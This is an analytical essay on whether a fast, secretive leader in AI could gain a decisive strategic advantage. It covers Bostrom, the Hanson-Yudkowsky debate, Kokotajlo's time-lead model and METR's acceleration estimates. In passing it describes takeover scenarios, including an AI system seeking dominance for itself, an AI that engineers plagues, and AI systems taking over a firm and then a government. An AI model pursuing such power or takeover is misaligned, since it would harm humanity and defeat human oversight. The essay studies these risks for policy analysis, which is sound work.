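# When a faster and more secretive actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage

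## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and how speed and secrecy might produce one

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority in technology and other resources so large that its holder could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He applied it to a project that builds a machine far more intelligent than people and gains advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder could also be a state, a company, or an AI system acting for itself.

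Much of the argument over AI policy depends on whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" to mean the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next and even a small lead grows. They expect the leader to then build better weapons with its better AI (drone swarms, cyberattacks, missile defences) and use or threaten to use them to shut down rival programmes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the mere possibility of such an advantage could set off an arms race, and they report that scholars disagree about whether the possibility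 is real. Some expect AI to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them, and other scholars think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

### An ability, not a monopoly or a takeover

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or at least been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who wanted the United States to threaten or launch a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. If the United States did have a decisive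 advantage, it did not use it. Bostrom therefore separates the question of whether an actor has such an advantage from the question of whether it would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The United States may not have held such an advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant noted that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that it had a decent air force and air defences by 1945. A few bombs might not have crippled it. Being the only country with a powerful weapon is not enough if it has only a handful and cannot be sure of delivering them.

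The blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* does not accept the split between having an advantage and using it. It counts an advantage only where the holder has "plausible political will" to exercise it, because a weapon an actor would never fire can hardly be decisive. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to release an engineered disease that spares a chosen few, but a democracy would not. This is partly right, since a threat nobody believes gains nothing. But governments and chief executives change, and their intentions can change faster than a rival can rebuild its defences, so it is safer to judge ability and will separately. The series also offers a test that is easier to check than "world domination", namely whether the actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development.

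A market monopoly falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, because the firm would also have to be able to resist the army. A company can make nearly all the sales in an industry and still pay taxes, obey court orders and lose its factories to a government that decides to seize them. In the reading group that Grace ran, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

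A first-mover lead becomes decisive only if it is large enough and lasts long enough for the holder to act on it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise that an early start in AI leads to a lasting geopolitical edge, which it calls the durable lead assumption. It argues that AI advantages erode much faster than talk of an arms race implies.

Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is, rather than on whether it has reached a particular level of technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across all cognitive domains. It suggests that no single step in capability may be decisive, and that a leader at level 30 could dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level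 29. The paper considers this at least as plausible as the view that advocates of racing seem to hold, in which AI at some level N beats everyone, including a rival at level N−1. Carl Shulman (2011) had reached much the same view about nuclear-armed states, arguing that a gap of many technological generations is far more likely to let one power safely disarm another than any particular generation is to beat the one just before it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology which would have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

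A possible exception is a field where attack is much easier than defence. Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* that a modest edge in one such field might be enough. His example is an AI system that is better at making plagues than humanity is at stopping them, but only moderately good at logistics. Even then, the attacker would need power plants and factories afterwards, and an AI system that depended on people to run them would cut off its own supplies by killing those people.

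### Why speed and secrecy have to come together

The *leader* is the actor in front, and a *follower* is any rival trying to catch up. The leader can pull away through *adaptation speed*, the rate at which it turns new information into better capability, and through *withholding*, keeping its discoveries, methods or products to itself. Either one alone is a weak basis for dominance, as a made-up case shows.

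Suppose the leader makes ten useful discoveries a year and a follower makes six. If the leader publishes everything, its speed also helps the follower, which ends the year with sixteen discoveries to build on. The leader has sixteen only if the follower publishes too. If both keep their work secret, the follower falls four discoveries further behind each year, however well it guards its own work.

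This arithmetic overstates the benefit of secrecy because it assumes that the two actors never make the same discovery. In practice they often do. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, so the British lead lasted only a few years even though the secret had not leaked.

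A leader can lose its lead through diffusion, imitation or leakage. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to other users and producers, with or without the leader's consent. *Imitation* is a follower's deliberate reproduction of what the leader has achieved, and it can begin with only the news that the achievement is possible. *Leakage* is the passage of withheld knowledge to rivals by any route, such as theft, a researcher changing jobs, copying, or inference from a product on sale. Publishing a paper is diffusion but not leakage, because the knowledge isn't withheld. The Soviet bomb involved both leakage and imitation, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to turn what they learned into a weapon.

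Speed and secrecy help each other because a fast leader has to keep its secrets only until rivals can no longer catch up. Bostrom gives an example with assumed numbers. An AI project takes a year to go from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and very rapid for the last three. A rival on the same path starts six months later. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the rival's rapid phase does not begin until month fifteen. A six-month head start, which is ordinary in technology projects, is therefore enough for the leader to reach strong superintelligence before the rival's progress speeds up. This result depends on the rival learning nothing useful from the leader. If the leader's methods leaked in month ten, the rival might skip much of its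 own slow phase.

Bostrom says that imitation makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, but he doubts that this effect always grows as the gap widens. A follower too far behind may lack the tools and skills to use what it learns, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. Bostrom adds that human organisations leak partly because their members have their own interests, whereas an AI system doing the leader's research would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

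But rivals have other ways to close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, at current levels of security, AI companies cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models. A competitor can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation that requires only ordinary paid access to the stronger model. And a state that expects to be dominated may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the lead becomes decisive.

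### The dispute over whether one project can outrun the world

The argument in its present form dates to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it over several weeks of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements secret, and continue improving until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

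The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed the outcome, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights". These usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a closed team misses most of them.

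Hanson then listed the conditions that decide how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if past wins help an actor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors need inputs from each other, or if information leaks. In his reading of history, the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. Of his additions, he put most weight on recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

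He also expected AI improvements to stay where they arose, because AI programs of the time had such different designs that none could use what another had learned. Each had to learn from raw data. If that continued, a self-improving system would keep the compounding gains from its own discoveries to itself. This argument has held up less well, because distillation transfers learned ability from one AI system to another through ordinary text. His point about recursion has held up better. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents.

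Christiano's position is closer to Hanson's. In the 2014 reading group he considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He granted that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His arithmetic depends on the starting budget, though, and a project that already spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the multiplier to reach the same size. By 2019 Christiano expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with continuous growth spread over many projects.

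Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, took that forecast as given but drew a different conclusion. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would still become able to gain a decisive advantage, because a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself while using everyone else's published ones need not out-invent the rest of the world. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, since people in ordinary institutions would still be doing the leaking. He admitted low confidence on that point, and after criticism, above all from Christiano, he announced a rewrite. His argument still changed the dispute, much of which had been about whether AI progress would be sudden. If he is even partly right, gradual progress does not rule out dominance, and the outcome depends on quantities that someone could try to estimate.

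### What an assessor has to find out

To judge whether a particular lead will become decisive, someone needs answers to seven questions. The later ones make little sense without the earlier.

1. How big is the lead, both as a difference in what the two actors can do and as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position?
2. How much faster does the leader adapt, and is the difference itself growing?
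3. How quickly does withheld knowledge reach rivals, by leakage or by independent rediscovery?
4. What does secrecy cost the leader in lost revenue, outside help and corrected mistakes?
5. Given those rates, does the gap close, settle at some stable size, or keep widening?
6. What will rivals do once they notice? They may race harder, pool their work, steal, sabotage or bargain.
7. Is the gap at its widest large enough to overcome the defences that other states would still have, nuclear weapons included, and does it last long enough for the leader to use it?

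## Measuring the lead in capability and in time

A lead can be measured in capability or in time. The *capability lead* is the difference in what the two actors can do or know, expressed as a ratio or a count of ideas. The *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports both for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index of model capability, or four months.

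The number of months a lead in points represents depends on how fast the follower is improving. If the follower doubles its pace, it covers the same 8 points in two months instead of four. A leader can therefore keep gaining knowledge that its rivals lack even as the time they need to reach its present position shrinks. Kokotajlo overlooked this in his 2019 argument about gradual AI progress and later found the mistake himself.

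### From a 30-year lead to a lead of months

Kokotajlo started from military history. He used the Elo ratings that rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have stood at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. If he is right, a state that had pulled 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. No state did so, because several were always near the front and kept each other in check.

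Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian, and the German example is shaky. The invasion could have stalled because the tanks of 1939 needed fuel and steel that the industry of 1910 might not have been able to supply. But a country that was really 30 years ahead would have built the industry too, so this objection weakens the example more than the premise.

He then applied Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At 10 times the speed, 30 years of progress take three years, and at 100 times they take 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should then be enough for a decisive advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a similar conversion in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the 1991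 Gulf War, a US-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI progress became very rapid.

The last premise was that a leader could keep such a lead by "hoarding" its discoveries, as Kokotajlo put it. He expected the discoveries to leak slowly and the leader to face little pressure to sell them, since AI companies could live for years on money from investors or a parent company, and DeepMind had not yet made a profit. Britain had tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that an entire economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and that the smugglers had decades to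 work.

He imagined a leading project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. By then, he wrote, six months would be equivalent to 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But by his own multiplier, six months would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

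### Two cars and a wind

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused leads measured in withheld ideas with leads measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, he wrote, a leader needs ten times as many withheld ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

In a toy model, several projects search for ideas. A project that finds an idea can share it with everyone or withhold it, in which case others can use it only if they discover it themselves. Each project progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

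Suppose first that all the projects withhold everything. The leader has 135 ideas and the follower 100, and both stocks grow at 10 percent a year, compounding continuously. After about seven years both have doubled, so the leader has 270 ideas and the follower 200. The capability lead, counted in ideas, has grown from 35 to 70. The time lead is still three years, because the follower needs as long to get from 200 ideas to 270 as it did to get from 100 to 135. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the car behind still passes every point three seconds after the car in front.

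The time lead would also stay fixed if progress sped up sharply, as long as each project's speed depended only on its own stock of ideas. The follower would then go through the same stages as the leader three years later, including the acceleration.

But most projects share at least some of what they find. Kokotajlo therefore considered a leader that discovers 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public sources, which the follower can also use. Suppose there are 100 public ideas and the leader has 35 secret ones, which put it 35 percent ahead. It then gains another 1,000 ideas, 900 of them public and 100 its own. The leader now has 135 secrets, almost four times as many as before, but the follower has 1,000 public ideas, so the lead has shrunk to 13.5 percent. At the start, the follower was growing by 10 percent a year and needed three years to reach the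 level the leader already had. If its growth rate has since risen to 100 percent a year, it now needs less than seven weeks.

### The time-lead formula

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let P be the stock of public ideas, all of which the follower can use, and let H be the stock that the leader withholds. The follower has no secrets of its own, and its stock grows at a continuously compounding rate g. After T years it has P × e^(gT) ideas. It reaches the leader's present position when that number equals P + H, which happens after

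T = ln(1 + H/P) / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The capability lead appears in the formula only as the ratio H/P, so a growing pile of secrets lengthens the time lead only if it grows faster than public knowledge does.

| Withheld ideas per public idea (H/P) | Time lead if g is 10% a year | Time lead if g is 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.0 year | 0.1 years |
| 0.35 | 3.0 years | 0.3 years |
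| 1 | 6.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 19 | 30 years | 3.0 years |

A leader with 35 secrets for every 100 public ideas is three years ahead at the slower pace and about 16 weeks ahead at the faster one. To stay three years ahead at the faster pace, it would have to raise H/P to about 19, an increase of more than fiftyfold. This exceeds the tenfold increase Kokotajlo mentioned because growth compounds, and at 100 percent the follower's stock multiplies by 20 in three years. The table also supports his review's claim that keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid AI progress is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. In the formula, both require an H/P of about 19.

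Economists had worked out the relation long before. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, divided the logarithm of the ratio between two groups by a growth rate to get the number of years between them. In his data, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37 percent higher than women's. Women's wage that year equaled men's wage in 1969, so the gap was also seven years. If both wages had grown faster and the 37 percent gap had stayed the same, the gap in years would have been shorter.

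Sicherl also distinguished between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. A lag calculated from past test scores measures the first, but the second is the time lead that matters to a leader. The past lag overstates the time the follower will need if progress is speeding up, and understates it if the follower is about to lose its supply of computer chips.

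A follower that reaches the leader's present position still hasn't caught up, because the leader keeps growing. Suppose a leader is 35 percent ahead and grows at 10 percent a year, while the follower grows at 12 percent. The follower reaches the leader's present position in two and a half years but needs 15 years to draw level. Sicherl's formula for the time to draw level divides by the difference between the two growth rates, which here is only two percentage points.

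### Which measure matters for power

Kokotajlo concluded that the shortening of time leads works strongly against a decisive advantage when many projects share in the progress, but his premises support a weaker conclusion. They imply that as progress speeds up, the lead needed for dominance shrinks in the same proportion as the lead the front-runner has. For example, a leader whose H/P stays at 0.35 is three years ahead at 10 percent growth and needs to be 30 years ahead. At 100 percent growth, it is 0.3 years ahead and needs to be three years ahead. It has a tenth of the lead it needs in both cases, so a general speed-up neither helps nor hurts it.

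The 2019 argument went wrong because it measured a lead at today's pace of progress but valued it at a faster future pace. A three-year lead today would be worth 30 years of progress at the industrial pace only if the follower were still three calendar years behind after its own progress had become ten times faster. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is a sound way to convert a lead in time into a lead in capability, but it gives no reason to think that a country one to three years ahead in AI now would still be that far ahead when superintelligence arrived.

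A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He suggested that if ideas are what matter, the number of years needed for dominance should have fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year, but he had no data to check this. The threshold of 19 is also very uncertain. It assumes that the relevant knowledge grew at 10 percent a year in the industrial era. If it grew at 3 percent, a 30-year lead corresponded to an H/P of only about 1.5.

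A time lead can be measured in units of progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long a deal to restrain AI development can hold, uses months of full-speed progress to measure both the follower's lag and the lead that would make a breakout decisive. It has a separate variable for the capability gap. A month of full-speed progress is an amount of work, so a lead in this unit can be compared directly with the lead required, however many calendar months the work takes.

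Calendar time still matters because a leader has to turn its knowledge into power, and some of that work (building factories, producing drones, training soldiers to use them) may not speed up when research does. A leader with 20 times its rivals' knowledge might still be unable to build anything with it in 16 weeks. So a leader needs a capability lead large enough to win a contest and a time lead long enough to prepare for the contest and finish it.

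In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote with Kokotajlo and others, rivals are three to nine months behind a fictional company called OpenBrain. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he now expects a closer race, but that even two months would span a very wide range of capability if AI were improving fast enough. The leader might use those months to buy computer chips from competitors, since the chips would be worth far more to a company with better AI to run on them. Buying chips takes much less time than building an arsenal.

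A count of ideas is only a rough measure of capability, because later ideas are often harder to find than earlier ones and most ideas have no military use. A reader commenting on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. A leader could have a modest H/P overall and a very large one in, say, breaking into computer networks. Assessing a lead therefore requires applying the formula to each important capability separately, with its own growth rate.

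### If leaks do not speed up with research

Kokotajlo's claim about leaks still holds after his correction, and it favours the leader. If research gets ten times faster but secrets take as long to leak as before, the leader will have made many more discoveries by the time the old ones reach its rivals.

Suppose a leader produces 30 percent of all the ideas it uses, and each of its secrets leaks after exactly three years. When knowledge grows at 10 percent a year, about a quarter of the leader's own ideas are less than three years old and therefore still secret. H/P is 0.08, and the leader is about ten months ahead. When knowledge grows at 100 percent a year, 95 percent of its own ideas are still secret, and H/P rises to 0.40. The capability lead is then almost five times larger. The time lead falls to four months, but it would have fallen tenfold if H/P had stayed the same.

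Even if nothing ever leaked, though, this leader's H/P could not exceed 0.43, because 70 percent of its ideas are public. Kokotajlo similarly said in the comments that slow leaks would definitely be a factor, but that he did not know whether they would outweigh the automatic shortening of the time lead. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods.

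Leakage also might not stay slow. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a leader that uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 might use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the earlier models. Selling a model would then give rivals some of the leader's advantage, and selling a better model would give them more. Replies to Whitfill suggest that the leader could keep its best models for internal use or limit how much outsiders can run them. Kokotajlo's assumption is therefore more plausible for a leader that sells little than for one that sells its best models as soon as they are ready.

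### Whether one firm could do it with 30 percent of the progress

Kokotajlo gave up the argument but kept its conclusion. He suggested that progress might be unevenly spread, with perhaps 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happening inside a single corporation. He thought this share would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if the corporation had it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

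Suppose that, in his own toy model, the firm withholds its 30 percent of new ideas and everyone else publishes the other 70 percent. Once the new ideas far outnumber the old, H/P settles at 30/70, or 0.43. That is far short of 19, and also short of the 1.5 that follows from slower industrial-era growth. The resulting time lead is 3.6 years at 10 percent growth and a little over four months at 100 percent.

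The result changes if the other firms stop publishing too. Suppose the nearest follower produces 10 percent of the progress and nobody shares anything. The leader then has three times as many new ideas as the follower, which corresponds to an H/P of 2. At 100 percent growth, the time lead is about 13 months. The leader is equally secretive in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the follower losing access to everyone else's work, which an assessor who looks only at the leader's secrecy would miss.

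The calculation holds the firm's share at 30 percent, but the share could also grow, because a firm whose AI systems do its research might pull further ahead of its rivals. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI systems speed up progress just by improving AI software, the owner of the most chips and the best algorithms controls the process, and power could end up in one country or even one company. If faster progress also requires better chips and new chip factories, it depends on suppliers in many countries, and power is more widely spread. The paper puts the chance that software improvements alone would make progress accelerate at roughly 50 percent, but describes its numbers as very rough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI systems writing better algorithms could produce a substantial lead, but only if the gains do not soon diminish with each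 round. Otherwise, they expect a lead large enough for a decisive strategic advantage to be hard to get.

Christiano agreed with part of Kokotajlo's case. He thought a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. He did not extend this to firms, arguing that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and so would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

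Kokotajlo was surprised that he and Christiano agreed so much, and thought they might have been misunderstanding each other. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one that fights a war against it. Usually, AI systems that the firm had built or bought would have taken over the firm first. Many small groups have gained control of large institutions, so Christiano's point about size does not rule this out. But the relevant lead would then be in persuasion and political influence, and a count of research ideas is a poor measure of how far ahead a firm is in those.

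## Estimating how much faster the leader adapts

A leader can be ahead because it started earlier or because it improves faster. A head start alone keeps the time lead constant, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, but a leader that improves faster extends it every month.

Suppose the follower's capability doubles every six months and the leader is three months ahead, which gives it 1.4 times the follower's capability. If the leader also doubles every six months, its time lead and the capability ratio will be the same a year later. If the leader improves twice as fast, it doubles four times during the year while the follower doubles twice, so the capability ratio grows fourfold, to 5.7. The follower would then need 15 months to reach the leader's current capability, so the leader's time lead has grown by a year.

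A leader that is s times as fast as its follower adds s − 1 months to its time lead every month. A leader that is only 10 percent faster gains a little over a month a year and needs two and a half years to double a three-month lead.

The leader's speed advantage can grow, for example if its AI systems do more of its research as they improve. This makes speed hard to measure, because on any given date the leader is faster partly because it is further along, even if the follower will be just as fast when it reaches the same point. An assessor should therefore compare the two actors at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. If the leader went from one level to the next in three months and the follower later took six, the leader is faster, but if the follower also took three months, the leader only had a head start.

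### Boyd's decision loop

The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 Sabres in the Korean War. He wanted to explain why the Sabre did so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more and its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvres faster. After a few changes, the MiG pilot was reacting to a position the Sabre had already left.

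In briefings from the 1970s onwards, Boyd turned this into a general account of conflict as a four-step loop. An actor observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the observations into what it already knows and expects, decides what to do, and acts, then observes the result and goes through the steps again. Boyd cared most about orientation, because an actor with a wrong picture of the situation will decide badly however quickly it moves.

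An actor that completes the loop faster gets "inside" its opponent's decision cycle. If one commander needs a day to complete it and the other needs two, the slower commander's orders respond to a situation the faster one has already changed. Boyd expected these errors to accumulate until the slower side became confused and could no longer act as a whole. A weaker force could therefore beat a stronger one by being quicker.

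Little systematic evidence supports this. Boyd supported his theory with battles he picked himself, such as Germany's defeat of France in 1940, and did not count the cases in which the faster side lost. Even the Sabre is a weaker example than it once seemed. The US Air Force claimed about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, but a 2008 RAND briefing cited later research that put the ratio at 1.8 to 1. Differences in pilot training probably explain part of that advantage.

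Research on companies comes closest to testing this. In a 1989 study of eight microcomputer firms, Kathleen Eisenhardt found that the firms that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and performed better. In a 1991 study of 32 organisations in three industries, William Judge and Alex Miller found that faster decisions were linked to better performance only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three. Both samples are small, and good management may explain both the speed and the performance.

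Boyd's theory is also of little use for understanding technological leads, because a company that copies a rival's year-old method still gets a method that works, whereas a pilot who responds to where the enemy was five seconds ago gains nothing. The theory is more relevant once a contest has begun. In a cyberattack, for example, AI systems might find a new way in before the network's defenders had agreed on how to close the last one. But Boyd gave no figure for how much faster an actor has to be, so an assessor cannot use his loop to judge whether twice as fast is enough.

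### Assets that take time to build

Getting faster may cost more than it is worth. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that firms cannot buy many of their critical resources, such as know-how and reputation, and have to accumulate them instead. These resources are hard to imitate partly because of what they called *time compression diseconomies*, which means that building the same resource in less time costs disproportionately more.

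For example, suppose monthly progress grows with the square root of monthly spending. To go twice as fast, an actor has to spend four times as much each month, so it finishes in half the time at twice the total cost. Some steps can't be sped up at any price, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Dierickx and Cool's argument was theoretical, so an assessor still has to find out how strong the effect is for each resource.

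This helps a leader that is already ahead, because a follower trying to do in one year what took the leader three will have to spend more than the leader did. But it also limits how much further ahead the leader can get by spending more. Suppose a researcher takes two weeks to design and code an experiment, which then runs for two weeks. A tool that makes the researcher's part ten times faster cuts the cycle from four weeks to 2.2, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the researcher's part took no time, the pace would only double unless the lab ran more experiments at once, which would take more computing power.

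### AI that does AI research

Dierickx and Cool also described "asset mass efficiencies," which can make a leader faster. A firm that already has a lot of some resource may find it easier to add more. AI research could be an extreme case, since better AI systems can do more of the work of building their successors.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems did this research without any additional computer chips. The answer depends on a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computing power.

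When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. If r is 2, doubling total effort doubles efficiency twice, and the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. If r is 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold to double efficiency once, and the workforce grows too slowly to offset the added difficulty.

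Let A be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far. A is proportional to R^r, and R grows at a rate proportional to A because the AI systems do the research. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling is faster than the last, even on the same hardware. If r equals 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

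The table below applies this to a leader whose first doubling takes three months and a follower that starts down the same path three months later.

| r | Length of the leader's first three doublings, in months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's after 3, 6 and 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 6, 12 | 2, 1.5, 1.3 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 2, 2.9, 12 |

The follower is always three months behind, whatever the value of r. If r is 2, those three months give the leader a twelvefold capability lead by the ninth month, even though its only advantage is its earlier start. If r is 0.5, the same head start gives a smaller and smaller capability lead over time. So a self-feeding process can make a short head start decisive.

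The equation cannot hold indefinitely, because with r at 2 it gives infinite efficiency in the eleventh month. Something it leaves out must slow progress before then. Eth and Davidson consider two possible bottlenecks. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think developers might find ways around both. For example, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get faster as the software improves.

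Eth and Davidson conclude that evidence on past improvements in AI algorithms is consistent with r being high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rely on flawed data and models, and that experts disagree so much because nobody has strong evidence. This uncertainty matters a lot because, when r is near 1, a small error in the estimate can reverse the prediction of whether a head start grows or shrinks in value. It is also unclear how well r describes a lab where people still do an important part of the research.

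### How much faster Anthropic has become

The most detailed outside evidence on a working lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this figure. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen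 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate also depends on how it analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across different methods. If a rival had continued at Anthropic's old pace, Anthropic would have gained almost 11 months on it in a year at 1.9 times that pace, but only about one month at 1.1 times and almost 23 months at 2.9 times.

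Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. Readers cannot check the rest of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the kind of withholding that matters for a decisive lead, because Anthropic kept back information about how it had become faster.

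Released models may not show the acceleration at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half.

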